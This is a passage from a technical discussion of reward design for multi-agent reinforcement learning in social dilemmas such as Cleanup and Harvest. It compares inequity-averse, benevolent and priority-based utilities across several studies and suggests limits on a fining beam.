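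For positive payoffs and s between 0 and 1, u rises whenever either payoff rises. The utility therefore passes the test at every p, however strongly it favors equality, since it has no term that directly compares the two payoffs. When p is below 1, an extra unit counts for more if it goes to someone who has little, which is the priority view. Fairness as Wei and colleagues use the term is closer to Parfit's priority view than to Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion.

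Powers such as x^0.2 don't work for negative numbers, so Wei and colleagues compute the utility separately for gains and losses and subtract the second from the first. The result still passes the test, but below zero it favors unequal payoffs over equal ones. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.2, losses of 7 each give a utility of −7, while losses of 4 and 10 give −6.46. In a game with fines, the formula therefore gives a higher utility when losses are concentrated on one agent than when they are spread evenly.

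The utility also uses each agent's future return instead of a smoothed sum of past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for apples it will eat later.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times with each method in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Pairs with the new utility earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish ones. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs with the new utility, but in only two of the inequity-averse runs. When each agent learned from the pair's average reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run. Those pairs earned 0.18 per step and scored 0.06 for equality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for the new utility.

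The drawback is that the agent becomes very generous. Wei and colleagues chose s = 0.3, which puts more than twice as much weight on the partner's payoff as on the agent's own. With p = 0.2, an agent free to divide 14 units would keep only about 3.6. Two such agents may do well together, but if one were paired with a selfish agent, the selfish agent would take most of what the two produced.

### Changing the scale of the comparison

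Demir and colleagues keep the envy term but change what it compares. They replace each agent's smoothed reward e with its position in the agent's own past range:

(e − lowest e so far)/(highest e so far − lowest e so far)

Suppose a low earner has a smoothed reward of 0.5 and has ranged from 0 to 1, while a high earner has 1.5 and has ranged from 0 to 3. Both are halfway up their own range, so neither is penalized. Comparing positions within each agent's range removes the false signal that arises when two agents behave alike but earn different amounts per apple.

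The new scale doesn't remove the incentive to harm. If the high earner's payoff rises to 2.4, it is at 0.8 on the new scale and the low earner is still at 0.5, so the low earner's reward goes up if the high earner loses. The high earner can even gain by harming the poorer agent. If the low earner has 0.9 and the high earner 1.5, their scaled payoffs are 0.9 and 0.5, so the high earner's reward goes up if it cuts the low earner's payoff.

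The method would also work badly with a fining beam, which Demir and colleagues did not use. Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is usually 1.5 and has ranged from 0 to 3. A fine of 50 lowers it to −48.5, which becomes the new minimum. About fifty steps later, the fine has faded and the smoothed reward is back near 1.5, but its position in the range is now 50/51.5, or 0.97, instead of 0.5. The lower minimum makes the agent look like the most successful in the group and the best one to fine again.

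Demir and colleagues made two other changes. One lets agents exchange estimates of how others are doing when they can't see the whole group. The other multiplies an agent's social weights by a factor that can be larger for agents with more power over the environment, to hold them to a higher standard. But in the inequity-averse version, this factor multiplies envy as well as guilt, so a powerful agent also gains more from harming anyone ahead of it. Applying the factor only to guilt would fit the stated aim better.

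The three changes together worked well. In Harvest with unequal pay, the low earners no longer stopped moving, and both types of agent harvested and fired less. In Coins with unequal pay, both agents learned to collect only their own coins. As with the evidence on targeting, these results can't show how much the new scale contributed by itself.

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi adjust the comparison differently. Each agent estimates how much another agent's presence changed its own current observation, as a number d between 0 and 1, and multiplies the other's smoothed reward by d before comparing. The envy penalty becomes α × max(d·y − x, 0). For an agent with x = 4 facing one with y = 10, the incentive to harm disappears if d is 0.4 or less. The incentive is strongest against the agents with the most impact, which in Cleanup could well be the ones that clean.

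Agents trained this way earned 54% more than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and 39% more in Harvest. Scaling rewards down reduces envy in general, which could explain part of the gain even if the estimates of impact were poor.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Kim and Sycara leave out the envy penalty and change how agents learn. Each agent computes one gradient, or direction of policy change, that would raise its own return and another that would raise the group's average return. If the two conflict, the agent takes the gradient for whichever return is lower, removes the part that would reduce the other return, and follows what is left. An agent earning less than average therefore raises its own return without lowering the average.

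Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step of this kind lowers neither the agent's own return nor the average. This rules out pure leveling down, which always lowers the average, but an agent can still gain 3 by making another lose 1. Kim and Sycara also prove that all returns eventually become equal if conflicts keep recurring until then. They report that their method achieved higher social welfare than the methods they compared it with.

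Mohamed and colleagues tried something similar with benevolence. Their agents estimate how much better or worse than expected things went for each of the others. They leave the reward unchanged and add this estimate to the advantage, the quantity that determines which actions training reinforces. The inequity-averse version of this update still reinforces harming agents that are ahead, because it gives their outcomes a negative weight.

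### Production and equality in Clean Up

Mohamed and colleagues compared these approaches among five agents in Clean Up, with eight training runs each.

| Type of agent | Collective return | Nash welfare | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, true rewards | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
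| Benevolent, estimates used in the update | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and forecast of future apples | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Their reward counts the average payoff of the others, so a cleaner can score well without eating. The formula gives no extra credit for giving an apple to an agent that has none.

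The best inequity-averse agents collectively earned about 12% less than the benevolent agents, but each got about a fifth of the apples. Their Nash welfare of 270 equals their average return, which happens only when returns are nearly equal. The difference in collective return is within the benevolent result's margin of ± 289. The poorest agent's return was 252 with inequity-averse rewards and 0 with benevolent ones, a difference much too large to be chance.

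This looks like a success for inequity aversion, so it matters whether envy contributed. Mohamed and colleagues don't give the weights for five agents, but in groups of three and seven, the same type of agent had an envy weight of at most 0.003. If the five-agent weights were similar, the equality came from guilt. Even if agents had a fining beam, an envy weight of 0.003 in a group of seven would make a fine worthwhile only if smoothing multiplied its effect about forty times.

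Inequity aversion reduced total earnings more in groups of seven than in groups of three. In groups of three, the benevolent agents earned 1,010 in total and left the poorest with nothing, while the inequity-averse agents with true rewards earned 820, or 19% less, and left the poorest with 216. In groups of seven, the benevolent agents earned 2,609 and left the two poorest with nothing, while the best inequity-averse agents earned 1,069, or 59% less, and left the poorest with 116. The averaging in the guilt term, discussed earlier, may explain some of this difference.

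Escape Room needs a different remedy, because agents can share the burden of pulling the lever only by taking turns across episodes. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's average return over past episodes, and reduced the positive rewards of any agent that had been ahead. This works like guilt over having been ahead, and it doesn't reward agents for harming others as long as the average returns are positive. Without the record, the same three of five agents lost 1 every episode. With it, the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode, but the group earned only 13.1 of a possible 17. The agents shared the lever but didn't coordinate, so too few or too many often pulled it at once.

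### Protecting a commons without envy

In Harvest, envy gave agents a reason to punish, which guilt and benevolence don't automatically provide. Benevolent agents can restrain themselves instead, because eating the last apple in a patch reduces what others can eat later, and a benevolent agent's reward falls when others' payoffs fall.

In the seven-agent experiment, benevolence made the group richer but the poorest agent poorer. With true rewards, benevolent agents earned 657 in total, compared with 211 for selfish ones. But one agent got about 560 of that, and the poorest got less than 1, compared with 28 in the selfish groups. When most agents hold back and none is willing to punish, nothing stops one agent from taking nearly everything. Benevolence in the update had a similar but milder effect, with 416 in total and about 8 for the poorest.

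Wei and colleagues had more success with two agents, which harvested at an almost constant rate throughout the episode and earned nearly equal amounts. That result comes from a single training run. The researchers list as a limitation that their agents tended not to punish free riders, since punishment helps maintain cooperation among people.

A threat of punishment doesn't require envy, as the bargaining examples showed, but an agent needs some reason to carry it out. The agent could be given a small bonus for fining another agent that has just taken the last apple in a patch. Issuing a fine usually reduces the agent's own reward by 1, so a bonus of 1.5 leaves a net gain of 0.5. That is less than an apple is worth, so agents would have little reason to look for offenders instead of eating. Unlike an envy term, the bonus depends on the offender's conduct and is the same whether the offender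 is rich or poor.

Another option is to transfer reward instead of destroying it. Demir and colleagues describe formal contracts, under which agents exchange rewards depending on whether their actions count as cooperative. If an overharvester had to transfer 50 to the rest of the group, the deterrent would be as strong as a fine of 50, but the collective return would not fall. The recipients would gain from every offense, so they must not decide what counts as one. Demir and colleagues point out that classifying actions often requires a central judge with more information than any single agent has.

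### Limits on the harmful action

A designer can also change the beam. Removing it is risky, because the selfish agents that Perolat and colleagues trained harvested much less sustainably without one. Milder limits on the beam follow from the earlier calculations, but none of these experiments tested them.

- **A higher cost.** With five agents, α = 5 and only the target ahead, a fine of 50 stops paying once it costs the shooter about 28. If it costs 50, it doesn't pay at any envy weight, because the shooter loses as much as the target. But a beam that expensive would rarely deter anyone.
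- **A cap on the damage.** If the target leads by 3, an envious agent gains as much from a fine of 4 as from a fine of 50. The cap doesn't weaken the incentive to fire, but it cuts the collective loss from 51 to 5. It also leaves the victim without a large deficit that would give it a reason to fine somebody else.
- **A waiting time between shots.** If each of seven agents could fire only once every 100 steps, fines could cost the group at most 3,570 per episode. The worst inequity-averse group in the seven-agent experiment probably lost more than four times as much.

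These limits work regardless of why an agent fires, which matters because a reward that passes the test can still go wrong in training. With seven agents, one benevolent group that relied on estimated rewards apparently ended up fining constantly. With nine, even agents that saw the true rewards and learned from the weighted sum averaged −1,720. The weighted sum does not reward an agent for another's loss, so a better reward alone would not have protected those groups.
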